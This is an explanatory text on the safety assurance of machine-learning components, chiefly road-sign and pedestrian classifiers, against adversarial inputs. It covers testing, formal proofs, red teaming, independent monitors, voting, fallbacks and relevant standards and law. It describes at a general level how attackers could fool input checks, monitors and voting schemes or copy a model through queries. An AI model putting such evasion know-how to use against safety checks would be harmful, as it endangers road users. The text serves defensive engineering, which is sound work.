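Engineers can instead run every attack they know of. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* recommends testing a model against the known ways of generating adversarial examples, and against inputs designed to cause other misbehaviour, such as "not a number" errors. This can reveal weaknesses with modest effort, and a model that fails has clearly not met a requirement to withstand those attacks. But passing is weak evidence that the model will withstand future attacks. Schwerdtner and colleagues observe that researchers typically find a way around a new defence within a few months of its publication.

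A proof doesn't depend on which attacks the testers know. One method uses a logic solver to prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a stated region around an input. Another, abstract interpretation, calculates a set that contains every output the network can produce from that region, then checks the whole set. This method won't prove a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one because the set may include outputs the network can't produce.

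The difficulty is choosing the region. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* points out that a mathematical region around an image tells us little about which real-world changes the system can tolerate. For example, a proof that covers changes of 8 brightness levels doesn't cover a sticker. Schwerdtner and colleagues add that realistic attacks usually aren't bounded in any norm, and that formal methods don't scale to large industrial tasks without losing rigour.

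Engineers also usually prove these claims only for particular test photographs. To extend them to future photographs, they need the statistical argument again, but an adversary may choose the scene as well as the perturbation. A system could avoid this problem by certifying each picture as it arrives. If the certified distance is greater than the length of the perturbation, the perturbation has not changed the label. The label may still be wrong, however, and certification by random noise is far too slow for a moving car.

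Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, can find failures that no list of attacks includes. A team might discover that a shiny sticker confuses the camera and the distance sensor at the same time. Dstl recommends making such exercises an integral part of testing.

When a red team finds no successful attack, engineers can't calculate a failure rate from that result, because the team didn't sample the possible attacks at random. The engineers do learn how much effort wasn't enough to break the system. If five experts with full access to the model failed to cause a crash in six weeks, an amateur with a printer will probably fail too. But that may stop being true as soon as somebody publishes a program that automates a better attack.

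### Why completeness remains an open challenge

All these methods leave engineers unsure how much of the adversarial domain they have examined. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* lists measuring completeness over this domain as an open challenge. It also lists challenges for the operational and failure domains, but engineers have a better starting point for those. They can break the operational domain into features such as weather and road type. For the failure domain, they can go through the system's design and ask how each component's failure would change the model's input.

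No such inventory exists for attacks. Both checks the survey recommends start from kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of, and the survey says both suffer from "unknown unknowns".

Engineers can't test every possible picture either. Researchers have proposed measuring how thoroughly tests exercise a network's neurons. But the survey notes that the benefit of reaching any given level of this coverage is unclear, so engineers have no basis for deciding how much is enough.

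Later research has made the tests more thorough. Kang and colleagues measured how well networks resist kinds of distortion they weren't trained on, and Gu and colleagues surveyed many attacks that delay an answer instead of changing it. Each addition lets engineers test more of the domain, but it also shows that earlier lists of attacks were incomplete, and engineers can't tell from a longer list what share of the possible attacks it contains.

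A safety argument can cover every input when the adversary has very few options. If a model's only input is a four-digit keypad code, engineers can test all 10,000 codes. A camera on a public road allows vastly more inputs, so engineers have good reason to limit what an attacker can deliver and what harm a wrong answer can do.

### Keeping the system safe when the model fails

The Safety Critical Systems Club says that even the best trained component is likely to have an error rate orders of magnitude higher than that of traditional safety-critical software. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate its wrong answers.

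Several layers of protection can greatly reduce the risk from chance failures. If a classifier fails on 1% of inputs and an independent monitor misses 1% of those failures, only one input in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker looks for an input that defeats both at once, so multiplying the two rates doesn't give the risk of an attack succeeding. Another layer helps against an attacker only if it leaves fewer inputs that defeat the whole system, or makes them harder to find or deliver.

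**Input checks.** A simple check stores the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data and rejects any input outside those limits. The altered school bus would pass this check. A better check uses a second trained model to recognise unusual inputs, but an attacker who knows about it can search for a picture that passes the check and also fools the classifier. Designers can't make the check very strict, because it would reject too many ordinary pictures. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of them and the camera takes ten a second, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

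**Repetition and voting.** The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests repeating a classification to guard against temporary hardware errors. This doesn't help if the same altered picture produces the same wrong answer each time. A system can instead take a vote among several models. If each of three models misses a pedestrian in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, at least two miss the pedestrian in about 3 pictures in 10,000. But if an attacker makes a picture that fools one model and has a separate 40% chance of fooling each of the other two, the majority will be wrong 64% of the time.

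Another open challenge listed in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* is how independent models are when they are trained on the same data. Dstl therefore advises developers to check whether redundant systems have weaknesses in common, such as shared training data.

A distance sensor is a better check on an image classifier than another network given the same picture, as the painted bus shows, but it can't read a stop sign. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks, which makes independent checks difficult.

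The system also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, the attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling either sensor. The first rule seems better for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it lets an attacker cause unnecessary stops more easily.

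A monitor written as ordinary software can check the model's output. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced template safety arguments for Dstl that include a safety monitor around a trained component. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a design in which a trained model runs alongside a simpler conventional program that performs worse but always behaves safely. A switch uses the conventional program's output when the model's output is unacceptable.

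The switch has to recognise the unacceptable output. "Speed limit 50" is a valid answer for a sign classifier, so a monitor that checks only for valid answers won't detect the error when the sign is actually a stop sign. A monitor with a reliable map could require the car to slow down at the junction whatever the classifier outputs. However, if the monitor controls everything the car does, the trained model no longer contributes much. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* also lists finding the right balance as an open challenge.

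**Restricted access.** Attackers can sometimes copy a model by querying it and recording the answers. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests limiting how many queries each user can make, adding noise to the answers, or passing inputs and outputs through other software so that users have no direct access to the model. It says these measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and can make the model less useful. Query limits require a reliable way to identify users, and noise makes the answers less accurate.

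These measures do little against attacks that transfer from other models, or against an attacker who tests stickers on their own copy of the car. Physical security is more effective where it completely blocks a route of attack, such as access to the camera's cable.

A system that detects a problem can fall back on a default value in place of a missing input or a failed output. Dstl says this may be just good enough for the system to reach a stationary safe state. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) recommend arguing separately that a system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context. Developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, handles the transition and follows a strategy that minimises risk once outside.

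The fallback works only if something triggers it. A car on a permitted road in clear weather may have no sign that a sticker has changed its classifier's answer. An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose. Dstl warns that people could easily "game" a system that is designed always to give way, so that it never does its job. A delivery robot that stops whenever anything comes near it, for instance, might be very safe but fail to make any deliveries.

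The safety argument is strongest when a wrong answer can't cause serious harm. Where developers can't justify enough confidence in a trained model, Dstl suggests building non-AI safety controls into the system. For example, a mechanical limit could keep a warehouse vehicle at walking pace, and a bumper could cut its power on contact. The claim that such a vehicle can't hit anybody at high speed holds for every input to its classifier, including attacks nobody has invented. Engineers still have to protect the limiter and the bumper from tampering, but they can analyse both devices with established methods.

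### What guidance, standards and law cover

The Safety Critical Systems Club covers both notions of an adversarial input in one objective: "Adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation are tolerated." The Club says that machine learning researchers often restrict adversarial examples to small perturbations, but that its objective has a "much wider scope". The objective also covers tampering with data and software, and inputs that waste time or energy. The Club leaves out general security matters, such as screening staff and protecting design documents, and refers readers to guidance from the UK's Department for Transport.

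This wording comes from version 3 of the club's objectives, published in January 2022. The club's working group has since published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SASWG, 2024), but Hawkins and colleagues still recommended version 3 in July 2026, and the web page of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* presents it as the group's guidance. Version 3 doesn't prescribe particular methods, and it states that the objectives aren't yet "proven through use". A developer who follows it must consider the whole adversarial domain and justify how much protection is enough.

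The University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* asks developers to identify, at every stage of assurance, how security threats could affect safety, because an attack can create a hazard.

Road vehicle standards divide the subject differently. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware and software failures, ISO 21448 covers functional deficiencies, and the two aren't sufficient for highly automated vehicles. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A sticker that confuses a classifier therefore falls under ISO 21448 if a child put it there innocently, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker did. If separate teams apply the two standards, each may assume that the other has dealt with the sticker. An assurance case can prevent this by naming the team responsible for altered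 scenes.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, whose 2025 edition covers both notions under different names. It defines adversarial examples narrowly, as inputs altered by a minimal perturbation, but it also covers poisoned training data and attacks that make a system unavailable. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary and surveys defences, but it doesn't set a level of protection that a product must reach.

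Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, describes adversarial examples in the wide sense, as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, with no limit on the size of a change. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against such inputs, poisoned training data and tampered components. The description covers the ostrich pictures, stickers and many other inputs in the adversarial domain. However, the Act leaves the detailed requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't directly govern a car's sign classifier.
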